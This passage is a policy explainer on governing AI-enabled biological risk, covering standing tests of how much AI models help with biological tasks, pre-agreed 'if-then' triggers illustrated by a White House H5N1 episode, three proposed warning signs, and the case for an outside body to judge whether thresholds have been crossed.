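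The Federation of American Scientists suggests setting up a permanent capability to test repeatedly, as models improve, how much AI helps people with biological tasks. This would shorten the delay because nobody would have to find money and recruit a team for each study. Officials would still have to decide what to do with the results.

The experts in Paris strongly supported "if-then" rules for this reason. Under such a rule, people agree in advance how they will respond if a test or event shows a particular danger. They can take time to debate the response before an emergency and act quickly when one comes.

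Panjabi describes using this approach in the White House. In 2023, officials learned that H5N1 flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. The officials had already agreed that the trigger for alerting him would be sustained transmission between people. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases and did not alert him. Agreeing on the trigger in advance prevented a false alarm, and would also have made it harder to dismiss signs of sustained transmission.

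He proposes three signs to watch for in AI:

- Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-designed sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory.
- AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

His responses include independent testing of models before release, tools for tracing AI-designed sequences, and wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines. But some of these have to be in place before the trigger, because a supplier that doesn't screen cannot notice the dangerous order, and without independent tests the first evidence that a novice has succeeded might be an outbreak. The hardest defences would take years to build, so a government that waited for the third sign before starting on them would be too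 late.

Parties that agree on a trigger still have to agree on who decides whether it has been met. In the White House, Panjabi and his colleagues could look at hospital data and advise the president. With an AI model, much of the evidence belongs to a company that may lose money if it admits that the model has crossed a threshold. Even the EU code lets the company choose the threshold. An if-then rule for AI would need an outside body that can see the test results and has the authority to require the response.
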